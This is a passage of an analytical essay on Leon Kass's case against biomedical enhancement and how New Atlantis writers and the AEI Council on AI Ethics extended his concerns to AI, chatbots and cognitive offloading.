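The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who favours enhancement, argued in reply to this passage that human nature also includes a capacity for murder, rape and racism, so a trait is not good just because it belongs to the species ("In Defense of Posthuman Dignity", 2005). Kass could agree, since he defends only the good parts of human nature. But then he has to show which parts are good, and he never argues that people now forget the right amount.

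Fukuyama offered a better reason for caution. He told the Council that evolution has linked human traits, so aggression or group loyalty may be connected to qualities people admire. Changing one trait may therefore unexpectedly damage another. This is a good reason to test a memory drug carefully, but it weakens as scientists learn more.

### The dispute over dignity

Kass and the Council often said that they wanted to protect "dignity." In a 2003 editorial, "Dignity Is a Useless Concept," Ruth Macklin argued that the word means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy. She also complained that the Council had used it in the title of its cloning report without analysing it.

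The President's Council on Bioethics included essays by critics in its commissioned collection, *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008). Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, argued in his chapter that people can protect human dignity without believing in an immaterial soul, because dignity depends on shared attitudes that they can maintain. The psychologist Steven Pinker reviewed the collection in *The New Republic* under the title "The Stupidity of Dignity." He objected that ideas of dignity vary with time and place, and that people readily give up dignity for something more important, as when they agree to a colonoscopy.

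Kass's chapter for the President's Council on Bioethics distinguished "the basic dignity of human being," which belongs to everyone equally, from "the full dignity of being (actively) human," which belongs to people who are living well. Meilaender's *Human Dignity and Public Bioethics*, published earlier in The New Atlantis, drew a similar distinction and found tensions between the two ideas in a Council report on caring for old people.

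Macklin's objection is fairly strong against basic dignity, since respect for persons covers most of what Kass wants from it. It is weaker against full dignity, because a person can freely choose a shallow life. Pinker's example does not count against full dignity, because an embarrassing examination does not make anyone's life shallow. But Bostrom also separates basic moral status from excellence, and argues that an enhanced person could have more excellence. The law student might become a wiser lawyer. Appealing to "dignity" cannot settle that disagreement, so Kass still has to show that enhancement makes people's lives worse.

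### Means that bypass the person

Kass objected to enhancement drugs mainly because people who take them cannot connect the changes they feel to anything they have done or experienced. People who face their fears can see how doing so makes them braver, whereas a drug would change them directly. They can also understand why a friend's arrival cheers them up, but a pill would cheer them up for no reason in their own lives. Kass also cared about effort, and wrote that a drug "to induce fearlessness does not produce courage." He did not object to drugs for being artificial, since clothes and ordinary medicines are artificial too.

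This objection mostly does not apply to the law student, because even with the pill she still has to read the cases and work out what they mean. Kass accepted that drugs to sharpen memory may help people to learn. He also allowed drugs that steady a surgeon's hand or keep a pianist's palms dry, because they do not supply the skill. He was more doubtful about a brain chip that could download a physics textbook, and asked whether its owner would really know physics. The Council was harder on students than Kass was. It thought that people rightly admire an exam result less when they learn that a healthy student took Ritalin, a stimulant. That judgment concerns how much credit the student deserves, and Kass wrote that the best activities do not depend on credit.

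A more general difficulty is that education and ordinary medicine also change people by means they do not understand. Small children learn to speak without knowing how, and their parents shape their characters long before they can judge the results. Most patients could not explain how an anaesthetic works. Kass answers that education usually works through words and examples, whose meaning a child can at least in principle grasp. He treats coffee and alcohol as partial exceptions because people drink them in social settings that give them meaning, but people could develop customs around a pill as well.

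Meilaender pressed him further in January by asking about genetic changes made before birth, when a child has no agency to lose. Kass admitted this was a problem for his view. Everyone's starting equipment is "magically given to us", he said, and it would make no difference to the child whether nature, God or genetic engineers had supplied it. He fell back on the claim that people understand some of what they do and should not give up more of that understanding. Sandel then asked about a drug that made a surgeon's hand more dexterous. Kass conceded he could justify a series of intermediate cases, though he thought at some point "you're going to be in darkness."

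Only a narrower version of Kass's objection holds up. He asked the Council to imagine someone who had taken a drug to feel joy at the destruction of the World Trade Center. The joy is grotesque because it does not fit the event, and it would be grotesque even if the person understood exactly how the drug worked. A similar objection might apply to a chip that supplied answers without any thinking, because the chip would replace the activity that people value, but the objection does not apply to a drug that helps someone think.

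### Ageless bodies

Kass begins his case against agelessness by imagining a world in which everyone has the body of a thirty-year-old until they die suddenly at a great age. He fears that the old would not make way for the young, who would take longer to grow up, and that people would lose interest in having children. He also thinks death would become harder to accept, and quotes the French essayist Montaigne, who found that illness loosened his attachment to life.

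William May, the theologian on the Council, disagreed from his own experience. He felt readier to die when he had finished a book or raised his children than when he noticed signs of decay. Kass answered that he had not meant Montaigne's account to stand alone. May's point suggests that extra healthy years could make death easier to accept by giving people more time to finish what matters to them.

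The Council also qualified Kass's praise of the natural life cycle, adding that people should not suffer years of "painful or degraded old age" or lose their wits. This is humane, but it excludes much of the decline that was supposed to prepare people for death. If the law student keeps taking her pill and still remembers her grandchildren's names at ninety, it is hard to see what she or they have lost.

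The social worries are more plausible. The Council acknowledged that researchers would have to find out which ones come true. Even if some do, a society could respond with rules about retirement or terms of office. It would need a strong argument to ask people to refuse healthy years. Kass suggests that a good life lasts about three generations, but he does not show that a fourth would spoil it.

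### Happy souls

The objection to untroubled happiness is the strongest part of the argument. Kass accepts that extreme guilt, shame and painful memories can cripple people, but milder forms are often the right response. A witness should remember a murder as horrible, and people who have been cruel ought to be troubled by what they did. He adds that no music lover would want a pill that gave the pleasure of Mozart without the music.

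This objection applies to drugs Kass describes that dull the painful feelings attached to a new memory if a person takes them soon enough. Researchers hoped these drugs would prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. The objection doesn't apply to the law student's pill, which may even make her remember her own bad behaviour more clearly. A drug that dulled her feelings would help her escape guilt she ought to feel if she drove drunk and injured a cyclist, but it might spare her years of illness if she survived a bombing. Kass's principle helps to separate these two cases, while the word "enhancement" does not.

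Kass's argument does not rule out mood drugs in general. Meilaender asked what Kass would say to people who feel that Prozac, an antidepressant, makes them more truly themselves. Kass replied that if something could be done for Eeyore, the gloomy donkey in *Winnie-the-Pooh*, he "wouldn't be averse to doing it." He objected to moods that have lost all connection with the events of a person's life.

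His last claim, which goes further and is less secure, is that people need to lack things to desire them, and that "if one cannot grieve, one has not loved." Meilaender asked how this fitted with Kass's belief that human longing points towards some fulfilment, since reaching that fulfilment might, on Kass's account, destroy the best kind of life. Kass said he was content to go on aspiring without a guarantee. The capacity for grief may well be part of love, but that is no reason to allow losses that medicine could prevent.

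## How was the argument carried over to AI and machine minds?

The journal's first issue included Kass's essay on enhancement and an essay on artificial intelligence by Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University. Kass worried about drugs that would leave people human but diminished, while Rubin wrote about people who wanted machines to replace human beings. The journal's writers later asked whether computers can think and whether anyone can build a machine that behaves morally. By 2026 some of them were writing about chatbots and what happens to people who let a machine do their thinking, a problem closer to the one that worried Kass.

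### Rubin and the extinctionists

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), Rubin described a prediction made by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and a few others. They reasoned that because computers keep getting faster and cheaper, and the brain obeys the laws of physics, engineers should eventually be able to duplicate everything the brain does, perhaps by mapping a person's brain and running the result as software. People would then either turn themselves into machines or lose an evolutionary contest with them. Rubin called these writers "extinctionists" because they both predicted and welcomed this outcome. He took them seriously as engineers, but thought they resented the human body for its illnesses and for desires that nobody can satisfy for long.

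Rubin traced their project back to Bacon, though he admitted that there is some distance between relieving man's estate and getting rid of man. He described a slippery slope from improving human life to redesigning human beings and then to abolishing them. He thought a faith in evolution makes the slope slippery, because people who see humanity as a step toward higher intelligence will care more about that intelligence than about humanity. This makes the argument narrower than it first looks, since a surgeon who restores someone's sight need not believe anything about the destiny of intelligence, and without that belief she has no reason to go on to the last step. Rubin's more practical worry was that armies, companies and hospitals will pay for much of the same technology for their own reasons, and he saw no obvious line between fighting a disease with chemicals and fighting it with tiny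 machines.

Moravec believed that a person is a pattern of activity in the head and body, and survives if the pattern does. "The rest is jelly," he wrote. Rubin replied that the machine version would think much faster, never forget anything and have different senses, so it would soon have little in common with the person it came from. He compared the two to an adult and the baby that adult once was, which is awkward for his argument because hardly anyone thinks that growing up kills the baby. He has better support from Moravec himself, who wrote that his immortals would have to "die bit by bit" as they replaced outdated parts of themselves, and that their old memories would at best end up in an archive.

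This dispute also affects whether Rubin's label, "extinctionist", is accurate. If Moravec is right about patterns, people who move into machines survive, and the label is misleading for someone who wants them to make that move. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* applies a similar term, "pro-extinctionist", to several movements popular in Silicon Valley, and acknowledges that many of their supporters would vehemently reject it.

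Rubin had a better argument about how anyone could judge the result. The extinctionists have to describe the machine future in terms that appeal to human beings, such as endless life and satisfied desires. But people want these things because they age and have unmet needs, and the machines would not. Rubin wrote that a lemur could not have imagined a good human life, and that people probably have far more in common with lemurs than they would with their machine descendants. He concluded that "any sufficiently advanced benevolence may be indistinguishable from malevolence." This shows that advocates of a world of machines cannot know it would be better than ours, though it does not show that it would be worse. Their uncertainty is a good reason to refuse a change that nobody could undo.

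None of this depends on AI being impossible. Rubin thought that critics who took comfort in some technical obstacle were betting that they knew the limits of human ingenuity. He asked whether the promised goods were worth having, so improvements in the machines did not undermine his case. On Futurisms, a blog run by The New Atlantis, Adam Keiper found many of the extinctionists' broad predictions implausible, while Rubin found many of them possible. The bloggers all agreed that none of the predicted outcomes was inevitable.

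Rubin did not propose limiting the power of computers, which he thought too useful to give up. He wanted people to understand better what is good about human life, including the love and courage he thought inseparable from being mortal. The philosopher John Messerly restated the essay without criticising it in *Summary of Charles T. Rubin's "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature"* (2016), but an anonymous commenter beneath the summary called Rubin "Panglossian" and thought it easy to praise the human condition in a rich country and harder when one is ill or poor. Rubin had partly answered this by faulting the extinctionists for ignoring hardships that ordinary progress could relieve.

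Nathaniel Comfort, a historian of biology, raised a harder problem in *Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2016), his review of Rubin's later book, *Eclipse of Man*. Rubin had recommended modesty, meaning that people should try to improve human life while remaining human, and Comfort asked, "Scale back to where?" He preferred to argue from ignorance. Genetics seemed to explain heredity completely in 1910, and people used it to justify forced sterilisation, so he argued that anyone who tries to direct human evolution now will probably make a mess of it too. A reply on The New Atlantis's blog listed places where Comfort had allegedly misread the book. Unlike Rubin's argument, Comfort's gets weaker as scientists learn more, but Rubin gives readers little help in deciding which improvements go too far.

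### Whether computers can think

Other writers for the journal were more willing to argue about what computers can't do. In 2006 The New Atlantis published Mark Halpern's "The Trouble with the Turing Test", subtitled "On the fallacy of thinking computers". The test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, is whether a computer can pass for a person in a typed conversation. Ari Schulman made a longer case in "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers" (2009).

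Schulman began with how computers work. Engineers build them in layers, so a user can click on a file without knowing what the transistors are doing, and the same program can run on quite different hardware. People who call the mind software and the brain hardware assume that the brain has similar layers, and Schulman objected that they rarely defend this assumption. He also thought the history of AI counted against them. In the 1950s researchers tried to write down the rules of reasoning. When this failed on tasks such as recognising objects, they turned to general techniques that find patterns in large amounts of data. Some later hoped to copy the brain neuron by neuron, which would produce intelligence "without understanding intelligence at all."

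Schulman's claims about what computers could not do are now out of date. He wrote that children's stories were still too difficult for them, and that no program could yet hold a sustained and convincingly human conversation. Chatbots now handle both easily. Researchers built them by training on data, the approach he had described as less ambitious than the field's original goals. He was right that this approach can succeed without explaining intelligence, but he did not foresee how capable the resulting programs would become.

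Better chatbots do not refute Schulman's separate argument about inner life, which is that behaviour alone can't show whether anything is having an experience. A teddy bear, he wrote, may comfort a child as well as another person would, "but we cannot say that it loves." He also discussed a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written instructions. Schulman accepted that such a system might seem to understand without understanding. But he rejected Searle's conclusion that no computer program could ever think, because one example of false appearances can't prove a claim about all programs. He thought nobody can be sure either way, which leaves the journal's writers no better placed to deny that a chatbot has an inner life than others are to assert it.

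### The exchange over Friendly AI

Rubin's *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (The New Atlantis, 2011) discusses "Friendly AI" researchers, who shared some of his fears and wanted to build advanced machines whose goals would be reliably good for human beings. It concentrates on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had proposed a machine that does what people ask, avoids causing them involuntary harm and learns about morality from its programmers' answers to questions.

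Rubin thought this led to a dilemma. If the machine learns ordinary morality, it will be as confused as its teachers but far more powerful. If it becomes morally wiser than people, some of its decisions will look wrong to them, and they will not be able to tell a mistake from an insight. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a machine to be a moral authority, but less so if its duties are more modest. People could recognise, for example, that a judge who never takes bribes is an improvement even if she is no wiser than her colleagues.

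Much of the essay concerns Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot". The factory's director wants to free everyone from work. His designers build the robots without the ability to feel pain, presumably to get more work out of them, and the robots damage themselves as a result. The director's wife, who feels sorry for the robots, later gets the company's head of research to make some of them more human, and one of these starts the rebellion that kills nearly everyone. By then people have nothing to do but enjoy themselves, and they have stopped having children. Rubin used the play to ask whether any good can come of making robots more responsible "so that we can be less responsible."

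Keiper and Schulman mostly extended Rubin's argument in their New Atlantis reply, *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*. They imagined a robot babysitter deciding whether a child may eat ice cream. The child has asked for it and may be very sad, and the robot has to weigh the risks of sugar and fat against the risks of too little fat. To guarantee that robots behave well, they wrote, "we would first have to solve all of ethics." Their argument depends mostly on the word "guarantee." Human babysitters make this decision every day without having solved ethics, and parents trust them because they are usually sensible. The argument is therefore effective only against people who promise an infallible machine rather than a reliable one.

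Keiper and Schulman also quoted Kass's friend Hans Jonas, who held that only living things have needs, and that needs give them goals. They inferred that a machine without longings could not understand ours, and that a being without longings very like ours "cannot be our friend." They may be right about friendship, but Yudkowsky had used "friendly" in a special sense, and a machine could keep a child safe without wanting ice cream itself.

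Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits, read the journal's criticisms closely. The New Atlantis reported that one of them, Michael Anissimov, credited Rubin with prompting his own doubts. When Rubin answered a writer on AI rulers by quoting Tocqueville on despotism, another transhumanist, Kyle Munkittrick, called this "half an argument" because Rubin had not explained why a machine despot would be worse than any other.

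### From Mills's proposal to the AEI council

In *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*, published online in The New Atlantis in November 2023, M. Anthony Mills urged the president to appoint an advisory council on AI modeled on Kass's Bioethics Council. He was responding to an executive order on AI that President Biden had issued the month before. Mills accepted that the government should regulate some uses of AI, but objected that regulators mostly ask whether a system is safe and fair, and so discuss the means to goals that nobody has examined. His council would include philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists, and its members would not have to agree. He acknowledged that critics had accused Kass's council of groupthink and of lacking technical expertise.

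No president took up the idea. In February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), where Mills directs a centre on technology, announced its own Council on AI Ethics, led by Mills. Kass is a senior fellow emeritus at AEI. The council has nineteen members and no official mandate. AEI states on its page introducing Boyd's *Off-Loading Ourselves* that council members do not speak for the institute.

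About a third of the nineteen members have a clear connection to the journal. Yuval Levin and O. Carter Snead wrote for it and also worked on the staff of the Bioethics Council, though none of the nineteen was a voting member of the Council. Schulman is the journal's editor, and Mills had published his proposal there. Christine Rosen was a senior editor there for years, and Matthew Crawford published his essay "Shop Class as Soulcraft" in the journal in 2006. The other members include an Air Force officer, several theologians and a specialist who evaluates AI for a medical school.

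### "Offloading Ourselves"

The council's founding document fills more than forty pages of the journal's Summer 2026 issue. Brian Boyd, who works on relations with religious groups at the Future of Life Institute, wrote it with contributions from two other members. Boyd, in *Offloading Ourselves*, lists five presuppositions:

1. People become what they repeatedly do, so a single use of AI matters less than the habit it may start.
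2. Human beings are rational but also dependent animals, who become autonomous through their relationships with others.
3. People need some vision of a good life in order to act well, though the council does not say which vision is best.
4. The council opposes the wish to merge with machines or give way to them.
5. When a whole culture adopts a technology, the habits it brings can become so deep that people stop noticing them.

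The fourth continues Rubin's argument against the extinctionists. Boyd's example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has written enthusiastically about a "merge" of people and machines and co-founded a company to achieve it. The emphasis on habit is newer. The document also cites Kass's "wisdom of repugnance", though cautiously. Gut reactions "may provoke more than they prove", but they give people a reason to stop and talk.

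In one of its cases, a regular churchgoer hears a sermon that is well organised and full of learned quotations, but the delivery seems forced. The pastor explains afterwards that it had been a busy week and that the sermon came from the AI. Boyd discusses the same problem using the example of a teacher who has ChatGPT write a lecture, and adds that it is especially acute for clergy. Boyd thinks the deepest issue may be what repeated use does to the teacher, because people who reflect on their experience and their audience also shape themselves. One could also ask whether the lecture was worse, or whether the teacher has devalued his relationship with his students.

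Much of this follows Kass, who asked what would still be wrong with a drug that was safe and freely chosen. Boyd similarly allows that the sermon may be a good one. Both begin with unease and then look for a human good that would explain it. Boyd's answer also resembles the strongest part of Kass's case, his doubt about a chip that would supply answers without any thinking. A chatbot fits that description better than most drugs do. The law student would still have to read the cases after taking her memory pill, but a chatbot can read them for her.

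But a chatbot changes the pastor's habits and not his body, so several of Kass's other reasons no longer apply. Kass objected to drugs that change people in ways they cannot understand, and the pastor knows exactly what he skipped. He has not altered anything that nature gave him, and he can write next week's sermon himself. If AI harms him, it will do so gradually, by making him a worse preacher or a less thoughtful man. That is partly a prediction and could be false, so the council needs data to support it, unlike Kass's judgment that joy at a massacre is grotesque.

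Honesty is also at issue, because the churchgoer learned where the sermon came from only by asking. Clergy have long read sermons from printed collections. If the churchgoer would object just as much to a pastor who announced he was doing that, the objection is to borrowed sermons in general, and AI has only made borrowing easier.

### Evidence on cognitive offloading

Boyd offers some evidence that people lose abilities through cognitive offloading, psychologists' term for handing mental work to a tool. He mentions research suggesting that people who depend on satellite navigation have less grey matter in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. This correlation could also arise because people with a poor sense of direction use navigation more. He also cites an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers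 found a potential for severe loss of independent judgment in one in every few thousand conversations, and milder cases in about one in sixty. The study shows how often people lean heavily on a chatbot, but leaves open whether they think less well afterwards.

A randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, tested the prediction more directly. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with their usual materials, a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, or a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers. The standard chatbot raised practice grades by 48 percent and the tutoring version by 127 percent. When all the students then took an exam without AI, those who had used the standard chatbot scored 17 percent worse than those who had used only their usual materials. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

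These results support Boyd's worry about habits and his view that different kinds of AI have different effects. He compares AI to an electric bicycle, which can take a rider farther or let the rider coast. But the trial concerned school mathematics and an older model, and an exam can't measure whether someone has become less wise. A pastor who already knows how to write sermons may also lose less than a student who has never learned the subject.

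Several of Boyd's most persuasive examples of good uses of AI involve people with an illness or disability. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at Notre Dame, uses it to describe her surroundings and to make mathematics problems her screen reader can handle. Boyd concedes that it would seem churlish to object, though he worries about a society in which machines replace the kindness of friends. The writer Meghan O'Rourke found that ChatGPT restored her sense of agency when chronic illness had sapped her energy, but later felt as if a ghost had "colonized my brain". The contrast between these cases seems similar to the distinction between therapy and enhancement, which Kass had hoped to do without.

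### Responses to the council

Nancy Berlinger, who studies ageing at the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, welcomed the document in *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, published by the center. She called it "thought-provoking, jargon-free, and useful" and liked how it linked Kass's work to present concerns. Her review is not fully independent, because she disclosed that Boyd had asked her to comment on a draft, but she had no part in the final version. Her title comes from an image Boyd borrows from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, of hospitals that replace personal care with the same artificial bouquet in every room.

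Berlinger judged AI empathy a little less harshly than Boyd did. She appreciated that a human being had designed an AI to show empathy, which people and institutions often fail to do. Boyd reports a study in which evaluators judged 45 percent of a chatbot's answers to medical questions empathetic, against 4.6 percent of physicians' answers. He writes that chatbots only mimic empathy and cannot enter into another person's inner life, which is a firmer claim than Schulman made in 2009, but he does not argue for it. A patient might reasonably prefer a considerate answer from a machine to a curt one from a doctor, even if the machine feels nothing.

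The sharpest challenge to the council appears in its own document, where Boyd quotes the journalist Jeremy Stern on Alpha School, whose founders use AI to teach children in two hours a day. Stern asks readers to suppose that the children love school, that they do better on tests than anyone expected, and that poor children gain as much as rich ones. If you still object, he asks, "by which principle would you justify stifling it?" In reply, Boyd cites Ethan Mollick, a business professor who worries that people who receive finished work from an AI will never learn enough to check it, but Boyd admits that Mollick offers an allegory more than an answer. Mollick's worry can at least be tested by asking the children to do the work without AI. If they can do it, the council will have to explain what else they have lost.
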